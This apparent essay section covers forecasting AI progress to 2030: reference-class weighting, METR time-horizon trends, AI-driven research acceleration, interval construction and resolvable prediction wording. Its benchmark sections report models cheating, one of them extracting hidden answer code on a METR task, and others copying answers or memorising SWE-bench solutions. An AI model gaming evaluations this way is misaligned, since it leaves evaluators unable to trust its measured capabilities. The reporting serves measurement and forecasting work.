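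These results support Fisher and Severini's view that much of the dispute is about history, but they also show that many disagreements are about causes, which researchers can investigate. The percentages are rough because they depend on how language models classified the statements and on whom Fridman invited. Only 37% of the 2,358 pairs of optimistic and pessimistic arguments about jobs contradicted each other.

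### Inside knowledge, money and self-selection

People at AI companies see systems before the public does, which could explain why some of them expect faster progress. Sarma and colleagues note that the most informative data on AI's role in AI research are inside the companies. But inside access is unlikely to explain the dispute between *AI 2027* and *AI as Normal Technology*, because people who work outside those companies wrote both. In Karger's survey, economists and a group of AI experts, about half of them from AI companies, gave the same median growth forecast to 2030. Sarma and colleagues also observe, though they did not measure it, that people who work in the same organisation and look at the same data often disagree about AGI.

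Financial interest is another plausible explanation, but there is little direct evidence for it. Sarma and colleagues note that the companies investing most in AI often make the boldest predictions about it, so their spending is not independent confirmation of those predictions. A company may also invest because it fears falling behind, whatever it believes about AGI. Financial interest can also motivate warnings. Fisher and Severini quote the investor Marc Andreessen, who accuses some AI executives of warning about the technology because regulation would protect them from new competitors. To find out how much a financial stake changes a person's forecasts, researchers could follow the same people's forecasts as they join or leave AI companies.

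There is better evidence that forecasts depend on who chooses to give them. Fisher and Severini discuss a set of expert surveys that helped shape the debate about superintelligence. The response rate was 31%, and about 68% of respondents came from conferences that the surveys' creators had organised. People who attend such conferences probably take AGI more seriously than other researchers do.

These figures show who answers surveys, but not who enters the field. People who expect AGI soon may be more likely to make a career of studying it, which would make specialists' forecasts earlier than those of equally informed outsiders. Specialist knowledge has not clearly improved such forecasts in the past. Sarma and colleagues cite an analysis of 95 predictions of when AI would arrive, in which experts' forecasts were indistinguishable from non-experts'.

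### Weighting two reference classes

A reader who is unsure which comparison is right can make a forecast with each reference class, then weight the two forecasts by how likely she thinks each class is to be the better guide. She doesn't have to invent a scenario halfway between them.

Suppose a forecaster is estimating the probability that American economic growth will average more than 4% a year from 2027 to 2030. She might put it at 2% if AI follows the pattern of earlier technologies, and at 35% if recent AI trends continue and AI speeds up research.

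She can get rough starting weights from Laplace's rule of succession. If a pattern has held in all *n* past cases, the rule puts the chance that the next case breaks it at 1/(*n* + 2). Electricity, computers and the internet all changed the economy gradually, so *n* is 3 and the chance of a break is 1/5. Her forecast is then

0.80 × 2% + 0.20 × 35% = 8.6%.

The forecast depends on which cases she includes. With only electricity and the internet, the weight on AI trends would be 25% and the forecast about 10%. If she added the microprocessor and the smartphone to her original list, the weight would be 14% and the forecast about 7%, though these two are so closely related to computers that they hardly count as separate cases. The rule also leaves out evidence about AI itself, so a reader who finds METR's trend convincing may reasonably start with more weight on AI trends. With equal weights,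 the forecast would be 18.5%.

New evidence should change the weights only if one reference class made it more likely than the other did. By Bayes' rule,

new odds = old odds × (probability of the evidence if AI trends are the better guide / probability if earlier technologies are).

Record benchmark scores should hardly change the reader's weights, because people on both sides expect them. Rapid adoption in hospitals and law firms would be more informative. Suppose she thinks there is a 30% chance that AI use in licensed professions will grow as fast as in software by the end of 2027 if AI trends are the better guide, but only a 6% chance if earlier technologies are. Her starting odds in favor of AI trends are 0.20/0.80 = 0.25. If AI use does grow that fast, she multiplies those odds by 30%/6% = 5 to get 1.25, a weight of 56% on AI trends, and her growth forecast rises from 8.6% to about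 20%. If it doesn't, the weight falls only to 16% and the forecast to about 7%, because she thought such fast growth was unlikely in either case.

If AI clearly sped up its own development, that would also justify giving more weight to recent AI trends. Kapoor and Narayanan acknowledge that their thesis is more likely to be wrong if AI achieves self-improvement.

The weights can also differ by question. In 2021 Kokotajlo published *What 2026 Looks Like*, an essay based on the AI trends of the time. Kapoor and Narayanan call its technical predictions "eerily accurate" but say its predictions about society mostly pointed in the wrong direction, which Kokotajlo has conceded. One essay is limited evidence, but it supports giving recent AI trends more weight in forecasts of what AI can do, and earlier technologies more weight in forecasts of how it will change the economy. This rule would fail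 if AI began to remove the obstacles to its own adoption, because faster progress in capability would then directly speed up economic change.

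## Stating uncertainty when the plausible range is unusually wide

Weighting two reference classes gives a single probability, but someone planning for 2030 also needs to know how far off a forecast could be. For AI, the plausible range is unusually wide because small differences in the pace of progress compound over several years, AI may or may not start to speed up its own development, and companies and governments can still decide to slow that development.

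### How small differences compound

METR's time horizons are a good example. In January, METR (2026) published three doubling times, which differ mainly in how far back the trend starts. Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026, had a horizon of about 12 hours at a 50% success rate. There are about 1,790 days from then to the end of 2030, so if the horizon doubles every *d* days, it will reach

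12 × 2^(1790/*d*) hours.

| Trend since | Doubling time | Horizon at the end of 2030 | In working years of 2,000 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 196.5 days | 6,600 hours | 3.3 |
| 2023 | 130.8 days | 160,000 hours | 80 |
| 2024 | 88.6 days | 14 million hours | 7,000 |

These figures show how sensitive the result is to the doubling time. They are not forecasts, and it is hard to imagine what a single task of 7,000 working years would be. The longest doubling time is 2.2 times the shortest, but the horizons differ by a factor of about 2,200. Even within one trend, the range is wide. METR's confidence interval for the middle doubling time, 107 to 161 days, gives horizons from 27,000 to 1.3 million hours.

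An error in the starting value matters much less. In a note on modelling choices, METR (2026) found that excluding publicly available tasks reduced Opus 4.6's horizon from 11 hours 59 minutes to 7 hours 11 minutes. Starting from the lower value reduces the 2030 figure by 40%, which is equivalent to a delay of about three months on the middle trend.

The three trends look much closer together if we ask when the horizon will reach a given length. They reach 167 hours, about a month of work, in January 2027, June 2027 and February 2028. When a quantity grows exponentially, a forecaster can often give a more informative range for the date it will cross a threshold than for its value on a distant date.

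### What METR's measurements can support

Since May 2026, METR's public tracker, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, has carried a notice that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with the current tasks. All three trends pass 16 hours within three months of the starting date. METR's suite has about 230 tasks, none longer than 30 hours. METR timed people on only 5 of the 31 tasks that take eight hours or more and estimated the length of the others. A different selection of tasks could often halve or double a model's horizon.

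In a note on the measure's limitations, METR (2026) calls speculation about horizons of months or years "fraught". All its tasks are self-contained, whereas most human projects that take months require collaboration. A three-year horizon could mean that AI can replace someone who gets regular feedback from a manager, or someone who works alone, and no METR task distinguishes the two. Horizons also vary with the type of work. They were 40 to 100 times shorter for tasks that involve operating a computer by looking at the screen than for software tasks.

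METR has since extended its tests. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues published the update in November as *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026). It includes much longer tasks and some that require judgement, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). In one of these, AI models designed new tests of AI, and METR's staff considered none of the tests useful.

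Outside researchers have found the trend in METR's time horizons more reliable than the individual values. The pseudonymous ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, allowed for uncertainty about how long people take to complete the tasks. This changed the doubling times by less than 10%, but a systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. Even this fairly robust trend allows a wide range of forecasts, because the 2030 horizon is seven times longer if the middle doubling time is 10% shorter than if it is 10% longer.

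Some doublings of the time horizon may also be harder than others. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalysed the results of 26 AI systems and found that tasks of 30 minutes are hardly more difficult for AI than tasks of two minutes. Raising the horizon from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. METR's trend since 2023 starts with GPT-4, at 3.5 minutes, so it includes this easier range and may overstate how fast horizons grow beyond 30 minutes.

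### Feedback that may or may not take hold

All three trends assume a constant doubling time. If AI speeds up AI research, the doubling time will shrink. In the AI Futures model, one parameter controls how much harder or easier each doubling is than the one before. According to METR's note on limitations, changing this parameter alone can move the forecast date of the first automated coder from 2028 to 2050, and there is little data to estimate it.

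Some evidence came in November 2026 from four METR researchers who had spent 11 weeks at Anthropic. According to Luisa Rodriguez's *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, their best guess was that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as a year earlier, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. They attributed about 80% of the speed-up to AI. Outsiders can't check these figures because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the researchers found most informative, as METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses.

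The estimate could be wrong in either direction. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) lists METR's own caveats that the index behind the estimate covers tasks that are easy to verify, which may exaggerate the improvement, and that progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make the later pace look faster. But progress could accelerate further as AI takes over more research tasks.

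In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) argues in four steps for the most dramatic conclusion. She works at METR but took no part in the study.

1. Capability depends on both computing power and better algorithms. If only the algorithms account for the speed-up, they must be improving two to three times as fast as before.
2. Finding better algorithms takes both researchers' labour and computing power for experiments. If the two matter equally, labour must have become 2² to 3², or 4 to 9, times as productive.
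3. Faster progress uses up the easy ideas sooner, which raises the required gain to perhaps tenfold.
4. If better models keep raising researchers' productivity, the acceleration compounds. A naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence, AI far beyond human ability, within a year.

The tenfold figure is close to the twelvefold gain that Anthropic's staff reported in informal polls, but METR considered those polls very weak evidence. The second step is also fragile, because if experiments matter more than labour, the required gain is larger and the feedback is weaker. The fourth step needs a productivity gain that keeps growing, which one year of faster progress cannot show.

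The technology writer Ramez Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that benchmark trends greatly overstate what AI can do in real research. Using data from Google and OpenAI on their own staff's work, he estimated that the length of task AI completes 80% of the time is about 9 minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. Extrapolations from benchmarks are 41 and 33 times as long, respectively. If AI improves at real work as fast as it does on benchmarks, a 33-fold gap is only five doublings, or less than two years on METR's middle trend. Naam thinks AI is improving much more slowly at real work, and that the gap is therefore growing.

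According to OpenAI's own figures in *Research acceleration* (2026), the share of two-to-four-hour research tasks that agents complete by themselves rose from 23% in March to 46% in October. The rate was 79% for monitoring training runs but only 25% for writing one kind of production code, and people remain central to the work. These data don't rule out Cotra's feedback, but they make it unlikely that AI could already run the whole research process.

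Well-informed people have reacted very differently to this evidence. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) quotes Kokotajlo as expecting an "intelligence explosion" in 2027, but notes that even most people who fear such an outcome think the extreme risks are a few years away. A forecast for 2030 should therefore give substantial probability both to worlds where the feedback takes hold and to worlds where it doesn't.

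### Decisions that change the path

Forecasters also have to allow for choices that nobody has made yet. Companies paused some training in 2026 and could do so again for longer. The Indian Express's *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI supported Amodei's call for a voluntary slowdown, but that Donald Trump and Jensen Huang, head of the chipmaker Nvidia, opposed it.

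A pause reduces the forecast more when progress is fast. If time horizons stopped growing for six months and then resumed their old pace, the horizon at the end of 2030 would fall by about half on the slowest trend and by three-quarters on the fastest. A lasting slowdown would have a much larger effect. Lengthening the doubling time from 88.6 to 130.8 days for the whole period divides the 2030 horizon by about 90. Someone forecasting the effect of regulation should therefore ask first whether it would slow progress permanently, and then how long any pause might last.

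### Writing down a wide forecast

A forecaster who expects one of several quite different worlds can describe each separately and combine them. Suppose she is forecasting AI companies' total revenue in 2030 as a multiple of their revenue in 2026. Revenue has recently grown about threefold a year, which would multiply it by 81 over four years, but few industries keep up such growth for long. She might write down these invented figures:

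| Scenario | Weight | Median multiple | 80% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demand disappoints or governments restrict AI | 25% | 2 | 1 to 4 |
| Revenue keeps growing, but more slowly | 50% | 8 | 4 to 16 |
| Growth stays near its recent pace | 20% | 64 | 16 to 256 |
| Something she has not thought of | 5% | 8 | 1/8 to 512 |

Each scenario has its own interval because some are harder to predict than others. For example, the economists in Karger's survey gave wider intervals for growth when they assumed rapid AI progress.

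The intervals are symmetrical on a logarithmic scale, where equal distances represent equal multiples. The midpoint between 4 and 16 on this scale is 8, which is twice 4 and half of 16, while on an ordinary scale it is 10. A logarithmic scale suits any quantity that grows by a percentage each year, since an error in the growth rate multiplies the result.

To combine the scenarios, she has to average probabilities, not the ends of the intervals. Assume that her beliefs in each scenario follow a bell curve on the logarithmic scale. The chance that revenue grows more than 16-fold is then practically zero in the first scenario, 10% in the second, 90% in the third and 42% in the fourth, which gives

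0.25 × 0 + 0.50 × 0.10 + 0.20 × 0.90 + 0.05 × 0.42 = 0.25.

So 16 is the 75th percentile of the combined forecast, which statisticians call a mixture. Repeating the calculation for other multiples gives the rest.

| Percentile | 10th | 25th | 50th | 75th | 90th |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue in 2030 as a multiple of 2026 | 1.6 | 3.3 | 7.4 | 16 | 76 |

The upper tail is longer than the lower one, even on a logarithmic scale, so a single bell curve would hide the asymmetry. The 90th percentile is about ten times the median, while the median is less than five times the 10th percentile.

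The 5% she assigns to unforeseen scenarios hardly changes the middle of the forecast, but it greatly changes the extremes. With it, the chance that revenue falls by more than half is about 1.1%. If she divided the 5% among the other scenarios, that chance would be about 0.1%. She can't justify the exact figure of 5%, but leaving it out would imply that her list of scenarios is complete.

This is also why she should report percentiles instead of an average. The mixture's average is a 106-fold increase, which is higher than its 90th percentile. Nearly three-quarters of that average comes from the unforeseen scenario, so it is mostly a guess about that scenario's far tail, the part she knows least about.

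Scoring rules penalise forecasters heavily for outcomes outside their intervals, so a wide interval may be justified even if it looks evasive. Forecasters should still base the width on stated reasons. A forecaster who thinks a slowdown is impossible, for example, should remove that scenario and accept the narrower interval.

### One person's range and a panel's

In *My AI Opinions*, published on Astral Codex Ten, the blogger Scott Alexander gives AGI a 25% chance of arriving by 2027, 50% by 2034 and 75% by 2045. He defines AGI as AI intelligent enough to do 90% of knowledge-work jobs. The middle half of his forecast spans 18 years.

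He gives separate reasons for different parts of the range. AGI could come early if AI speeds up its own development, which he calls one of the biggest blank spots in his model. It could come later if computing power runs short or AI cannot learn continuously on the job. He leaves probability for the unforeseen by including dates after 2045, which allow for the views of sceptics such as Narayanan and Kapoor and for the possibility that he is "fundamentally wrong about everything".

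Interpolating between his first two dates gives about a 36% chance of AGI by the end of 2030. His forecast for the economy is much more cautious. He gives only a 25% chance that AI will be doing half of knowledge-work jobs within three years of being able to do 90% of them. If that delay is independent of when AGI arrives, the chance of AGI by 2027 followed by such fast adoption is

0.25 × 0.25 ≈ 0.06.

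AGI that arrived in 2028 or 2029 and spread even faster would add a little to this. A link between early arrival and fast adoption would too, because the rapid self-improvement that brought AGI early could also help firms adopt it. Still, his figures make it unlikely that AI will be doing half of knowledge-work jobs by the end of 2030.

A reader who consults only one expert sees only part of the uncertainty. Murphy and colleagues found that 49% of the total uncertainty in the Forecasting Research Institute's panel came from experts' own uncertainty and 51% from disagreement between them. For example, the experts estimated the chance that AI will solve or substantially help to solve a Millennium Prize Problem (one of seven famous problems in mathematics) by 2040. A quarter of them put it above 81%, and another quarter put it below 30%.

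This split suggests that a reader with no reason to prefer one expert should use an interval roughly 40% wider than the typical expert's. If disagreement adds as much variance as the typical expert's own uncertainty, the total variance doubles and the standard deviation grows by a factor of √2 ≈ 1.4. The correction is smaller for economic growth, where the economists' own uncertainty accounted for about 84% of the variance. They may agree more because they all start from the same long record of growth near 2%.

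### Risk and uncertainty

The economist Frank Knight argued in 1921 that doubt cannot always be expressed as a probability. He used "risk" for situations where people can calculate or measure the odds, as with dice or fire insurance, and "uncertainty" for situations too unusual to have a group of similar cases to measure.

Two identical probabilities can differ in how much new evidence would change them. Two urns like those in Daniel Ellsberg's 1961 paper illustrate this. One contains 50 red and 50 black balls, and the other contains 100 red and black balls in unknown proportions. Someone with no further information might put the chance of drawing red at 50% for both. If she then draws five red balls in a row from each urn, returning the ball each time, her probability for the first urn stays at 50%, but Laplace's rule of succession raises her probability for the second to 6/7, or about 86%.

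Many forecasts about AI resemble the second urn. A forecaster can convey this by stating how far a particular piece of evidence would move her probability, or by giving a range of probabilities. In the earlier example of American growth above 4%, she could report the 2% and 35% from the two reference classes alongside the combined 8.6%. Readers would then see that the 8.6% depends almost entirely on how she weighted the two classes.

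### The case that some AI probabilities have no sound basis

In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024, reposted October 2026), Narayanan and Kapoor go further, arguing that governments should not rely on estimates of the probability that AI will cause human extinction. They know of three ways to justify a probability to a sceptic.

- **From past cases.** An insurer predicts a driver's accident risk from the records of similar drivers. Human extinction from AI has no similar cases. People have suggested animal extinctions, the Industrial Revolution and deadly accidents, but none of these shows how likely it is that someone will build superintelligent AI or lose control of it.
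- **From theory.** Astronomers can estimate the chance of a catastrophic asteroid impact because it is a purely physical process. No comparable theory exists for AI.
- **From personal judgement.** This leaves the forecaster's own estimate, which may be no more than a guess. Stating it as a number makes it look like the result of a tested method.

They object to using such forecasts to justify public policy. They don't mind them as an academic activity, and they accept that companies might find them helpful. But they think a government that restricts people's freedom has to justify doing so with more than a number that reasonable people can reject. One of their examples is a ban on releasing AI models openly, which would certainly disadvantage some people in order to address a speculative risk.

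One reply is that every event is unique in some respects. Narayanan and Kapoor quote the forecasting researcher Philip Tetlock, who says that a Greek exit from the euro would have been unprecedented but could still be classed as a failed negotiation, a withdrawal from an international agreement or a forced currency conversion. They accept that the difference is a matter of degree, but consider extinction from AI much less like any past case than Tetlock's examples are.

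Defenders of such probabilities can also point out that superforecasters have stayed unusually accurate over several years of geopolitical questions, many of which had no obvious reference class. This is good evidence that judgement can produce useful probabilities, but mainly for events that are neither very rare nor very distant. If someone gives each of 300 unrelated events a 1% chance, and 1% is exactly right, there is still about a 5% chance that none of them happens. It therefore takes hundreds of settled questions to show that a forecaster's 1% should have been 0.1%, and nobody has such a record on the end of humanity.

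Bayesian philosophers and statisticians argue that people who refuse to state probabilities still act on them. A government that does nothing about a risk is acting as if its probability, multiplied by the harm, were too small to justify the cost of prevention. Words such as "unlikely" don't help, because one reader may take them to mean 1% and another 20%. These are strong reasons to state probabilities explicitly. But a decision implies only a range of probabilities, and forecasters may have no good grounds for choosing a particular figure within it.

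The two sides are closer on policy than this suggests. Officials can defend a measure without choosing a number if it is worthwhile at any probability between 0.1% and 10%. If it is worthwhile only above 5%, the case for it depends on the kind of estimate that Narayanan and Kapoor distrust, and officials need another justification.

### Which questions about 2030 the objection covers

Narayanan and Kapoor limit their argument to existential risk. They write that quantifying forecasts is generally good, and Narayanan advises the Forecasting Research Institute's panel and co-wrote its paper. The same tests, whether there are past cases or a reliable theory, can still apply to other questions.

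| Question about 2030 | Grounds for a probability | Does the objection hold? |
|---|---|---|
| Will American growth average between 1% and 4%? | Decades of data and past forecasts | No |
| What share of working hours will involve AI? | A few years of surveys, and the spread of earlier technologies | No, though the range is wide |
| Will AI research sustain its own acceleration? | Recent measurements and a partial theory, but no past case | Partly |
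| Will growth reach 30% a year? | Models that disagree about the economics, and no past case in a developed economy | Largely |
| Will AI cause human extinction? | No past case and no tested theory | Yes |

Evidence can support some of the probabilities in a forecast and not others. An economist can defend her 10th and 90th percentiles for growth with historical data and the errors of earlier forecasts. If she also puts the chance of 30% growth at 0.5%, she can't tell from that evidence whether the right figure is 0.05% or 5%. She would do better to give that range and explain what would have to happen before growth could reach 30%.

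The evidence on the questions in the middle of the table can improve before 2030. If companies published more of the kind of evidence that Anthropic redacted, forecasters could estimate the strength of the feedback instead of guessing.

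## Writing a prediction that can be settled

A forecast can be tested only if the forecaster wrote down beforehand what evidence would count for or against it. "AI will transform office work by 2030" doesn't meet that standard. In January 2031, someone who gave it a 70% chance could claim success by pointing to the widespread use of AI tools, while someone who gave it 20% could claim success because the same people were still doing the same jobs.

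### What to write down

A prediction that can be settled names a quantity, a threshold or interval, a source and a date. It also has a rule for revised data and says who decides if the source disappears. Here is an example about AI use in American firms:

> At least 40% of US employer firms, counting each firm once, will report in the Census Bureau's Business Trends and Outlook Survey that they used AI in any business function in the past two weeks. The result is the average of all collection periods that end between 1 October and 31 December 2030, using the figures on the Bureau's website on 1 March 2031. If the Bureau publishes nothing for that quarter, the result comes from the next quarter with data, up to the end of 2031. If the survey has ended, two people named here will choose the closest official survey. If they can't agree, the question is void.

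The prediction includes the phrase "counting each firm once" because large firms are more likely to use AI. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion*, a working paper based on the same survey, found that 18% of firms used AI between November 2025 and January 2026. The figure was 32% when firms were weighted by employment.

Informed people should disagree about whether the threshold will be reached. According to the U.S. Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026), 19.8% of firms were using AI in early May 2026, about 2.5 points more than half a year earlier. At that pace the share would reach about 42% in late 2030, so a forecaster who expects faster adoption should assign a high probability to its reaching 40% by then, and one who expects a plateau should assign a low one. Forecasters can also state an 80% credible interval, which reveals more about their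 beliefs than a probability for one threshold.

An average over a quarter keeps a single unusual reading from deciding the question. The rule for missing data is needed because data collection can be interrupted. The U.S. Census Bureau's *Business Trends and Outlook Survey Methodology V6* records that a government shutdown stopped collection from 1 October to 13 November 2025, so without such a rule, a question about AI use in October 2025 would have had no answer.

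Revisions to data can change a forecast's starting point as well as the result. Murphy and colleagues asked their expert panel what share of American work hours generative AI would assist in 2030, and the median answer was 18%. The panelists had seen a current figure of 2%, from an early version of a study whose later version implied 4.1%. A panelist who reached 18% by assuming ninefold growth would have answered 37% with the newer figure. Forecasters should therefore state a level rather than a multiple, and record the baseline they used.

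### Testing the wording

The easiest way to apply Metaculus's test is to list what someone who could see the future would still have to ask. To judge the forecast that "most American firms will use AI in 2030", that person would have to ask which survey will be used, because the claim is already true today by some surveys and false by others. The Census survey put the share at 18% around the start of 2026, while an executive survey from the same months put it at 78%, according to @IT's *AIで生産性は上がらない* (2026). In August 2026, Goldman Sachs surveyed small businesses that had been through its training programme and found that 86% used AI, according to The Tribune's *AI adoption among US small businesses reaches 86 pc* (2026).

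Numbers alone don't guarantee that a prediction can be settled. *Predictions on AI (2026–2060)* (Ren and Khoja, 2025) gives probabilities for several dozen dated events, and their wording ranges from very good to unusable. One prediction is that by the end of 2028 AI will rewrite an open-source program of more than 500,000 lines in another programming language, and the new version will pass all the project's existing automated tests. The clairvoyant could answer that much at once. But the prediction also requires the open-source community to "mostly agree" after several months that the program still works, and she would have to ask who belongs to the community and how to measure its opinion.

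Their prediction that AI hallucinations (confident false statements) will be nearly a solved problem comes true if people widely acknowledge the improvement, or if a leading company shows that its model hallucinates about a hundredth as often as GPT-4 on the company's internal tests. The second condition could be met while users still complain about false answers every day. Each alternative condition makes the prediction more likely to come true, so a forecaster should include only those she would accept as sufficient on their own.

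A writer rarely notices gaps in her own question because she knows what she meant. It helps to give the draft to someone who expects the opposite result and ask them to look for a reading that would let them win.

### Office work in five questions

Several official statistics measure things that should change if office work has been transformed, though none measures the transformation itself. The thresholds below are illustrative, and each question would need the same rules for dates, revisions and missing data as the example above.

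1. **Will at least 60% of firms in finance and insurance use AI in the fourth quarter of 2030?** The source is the Census survey, which showed 33.9% in May 2026, with no significant change since December. This leaves out how much they use it. A firm where one person drafts letters with a chatbot counts the same as an insurer that has automated its claims.

2. **Will generative AI assist at least 18% of American work hours in 2030?** The baseline is the 4.1% for November 2024, and the source is the next edition of the same study. If the study ends, a replacement may be available. According to FedScoop's *Labor seeks public feedback ahead of nationwide AI survey launch* (2026), the Bureau of Labor Statistics plans to start a survey of AI use, including time spent on it, in January 2027. Assisted hours leave out work that AI does alone. If AI replaced a whole department, the measure could fall.

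3. **Will labour productivity grow by at least 3% a year from the fourth quarter of 2026 to the fourth quarter of 2030?** The source is the Bureau of Labor Statistics' series on output per hour in the nonfarm business sector. Growth in this series averaged about 1.5% a year from 2007 to 2019 and about 2.1% over the whole period since 1947. The series covers factories and restaurants as well as offices, and it doesn't show why productivity rose.

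4. **Will the participation rate of people aged 25 to 54 average less than 82% in 2030?** The same bureau's household survey put it between 83% and 84% in 2025. Choosing this age group largely removes the effect of retirement. But the rate would miss office workers who lost their jobs and kept applying for new ones, since they still count as participants. It would also miss pay cuts and moves into other occupations.

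5. **Will at least six of nine named labour economists agree in February 2031 that AI has transformed office work?** They would answer a fixed question: "Do most American office workers spend more than half of their time on different tasks from those of 2026, mainly because of AI?" There is no baseline, and the result depends partly on who the nine are.

The third question needs a formula as well as a source. If *P* is output per hour in the fourth quarter of a year, average growth is

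(*P*₂₀₃₀ / *P*₂₀₂₆)^(1/4) − 1,

so the threshold of 3% requires output per hour to rise by 12.6% in total. American executives in the survey that @IT describes expected AI to raise their firms' productivity by 2.3% over three years, or almost 0.8 points a year. Added to the long-run 2.1%, this would bring growth to about 2.9%, just below the threshold.

### What is easy to measure and what matters

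The Census question is the easiest of the five to settle and the least informative about transformation. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* found that 57% of the firms using AI used it in three or fewer business functions. In the Goldman Sachs survey, only 18% of the businesses using AI had fully integrated it into their core operations. A forecaster could therefore predict adoption correctly while misjudging how much AI transforms businesses.

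The panel's question is much closer to what people mean by transformation, but experts would have to judge what most workers do all day and whether AI is the reason. Official data will give them limited help in identifying the cause. The Foundation for American Innovation points out that the government's household survey, even if expanded, could not reliably identify AI's effect on employment.

Using several proxies (measurable stand-ins for the outcome) limits the error if one of them is a poor measure. The forecaster has to decide beforehand how to combine them, or she will be tempted to emphasise the ones that support her forecast. She could define transformation as a "yes" to at least three of the five questions. She can't calculate the chance of that from the separate probabilities alone. If she gives each question 30%, the chance of at least three is about 16% if they are independent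 and 30% if they always have the same answer. Adoption and assisted hours will probably rise together, so she should forecast the combined result directly.

A panel vote suits outcomes that have no usable statistic. Murphy and colleagues chose one for the overall pace of AI progress, since no single number combines research, coding and robotics. Ren and Khoja sometimes name a single judge instead. For example, the mathematician Daniel Litt would decide whether AI can write a number theory paper good enough for a leading journal. A named expert is far better than "broad consensus", but Litt may decline or be unavailable in 2029, and Ren and Khoja name no substitute. A panel with substitutes avoids this problem. Its members should see the same evidence before they vote and should not have made forecasts on the question.

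Even a question with a number, a date and a respected source can fail if the source changes how it measures things. This happened at least five times between late 2025 and September 2026.

### ARC-AGI-3: two scores for one model

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of simple games in which the player has to work out the rules and the goal without instructions. When OpenAI released its GPT-6 Astra model in September 2026, the foundation that runs the test published two scores for it, 62.7% and 99.9%. Both yes and no were therefore defensible answers to the question "Will an AI system score at least 90% on ARC-AGI-3 in 2026?"

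ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* explains that the scores come from different harnesses, the software that connects a model to the test. With the Standard harness, a model carries forward only the notes it chooses to keep. The Provider Adapter harness also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between moves and condenses long histories. The choice of harness made more difference than the amount of reasoning. Astra still scored 96.7% with the Provider Adapter when its reasoning effort was set to "none".

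OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) had argued for such a change in July. It reported that similar settings raised an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, from 13.3% to 38.3% on the public games, and recommended them because OpenAI uses them in its own products. ARC Prize prefers the Standard harness for comparing companies because every model works under the same conditions. Both positions are reasonable, since a fair comparison between companies is a different goal from describing what customers can get.

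Mixing them is a mistake, though an easy one to make. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* traces a popular comparison of Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, which TNW had itself published. The 7.8% came from the Standard harness, so the matching score for Astra is 62.7%. This clause would have prevented the dispute:

> A score counts only if ARC Prize has verified it on its Semi-Private games, using the harness it uses to compare models from different companies. Any reasoning effort or cost is allowed.

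The clause identifies the harness by its purpose because someone writing the question in spring could not have known what ARC Prize would call its harnesses in September.

### METR: whether cheating counts as success

METR's time horizon at a 50% success rate depends on how METR treats attempts in which a model cheats, even though this measure seemed to leave forecasters the least room to argue about definitions. When METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol in June, the model cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same harness. In one task, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer.

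| Treatment of cheating | Time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Failure (METR's standard rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out of the data | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Success | More than 270 hours | Not given |

METR considers none of these figures a robust measurement. Naming the standard rule would therefore settle which number to use, but not whether to trust it. Ren and Khoja gave a 90% chance that AI would handle software tasks of eight hours or more by March 2027, according to METR "and/or other publicly available evaluations". GPT-5.6 Sol's 11.3 hours is above that threshold, but the interval around it starts at five. A better clause would cover both problems:

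> METR's central estimate, calculated under its standard rule that cheating counts as failure, determines whether the model passes the threshold. If METR says the estimate is not robust, the model passes only if the whole 95% confidence interval lies above the threshold.

Under this clause, GPT-5.6 Sol would not have passed eight hours. The clause is strict enough that a very capable model could fail just because METR had too few long tasks to measure it precisely. Forecasters who dislike that can wait for a later model or a better set of tasks, provided they write down that choice in advance.

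### SWE-bench: faulty tasks

SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 real software problems. A model solves a problem if its changes pass automated tests. Ren and Khoja gave an 85% chance that a leading system would score above 90% by the end of August 2026. In February, OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reported an audit of 138 problems that an OpenAI model had often failed to solve. At least 59.4% were faulty, mostly because the tests required details missing from the problem description, such as a particular function name.

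That is about 82 problems, or 16% of the full set. A model that solved every other problem would score 83.6%, so a score above 90% requires passing at least 33 of the 82. A model can do this by guessing what the tests require or by reproducing memorized answers. OpenAI found that all the leading models it checked had seen some of the problems and solutions in training. So a score above 90% would have satisfied Ren and Khoja's wording without showing the progress they had in mind.

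Naming a replacement benchmark would not have solved the problem here. OpenAI recommended SWE-Bench Pro in February, then withdrew the recommendation in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* after estimating that about 30% of the benchmark's 731 public tasks were broken. The best score had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. If all the broken tasks had rejected correct solutions, a model could not have scored much above 70% without cheating. But some tests accepted incomplete solutions, and The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that some models had copied answers from the projects' histories.

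OpenAI has an interest in how people judge its models, but it published detailed examples of the faults, and experienced software engineers reviewed the tasks in both audits. The clause should specify how to judge a benchmark instead of which one to use next:

> If a published audit finds that more than 5% of all the tasks are faulty, only the remaining tasks count. If nobody publishes a score for those tasks within six months, or if the audit shows that the answers were in the models' training data, three named judges choose another test whose tasks are newer than that data. If they find none, the question is void.

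### FrontierMath: a corrected test that AI then mastered

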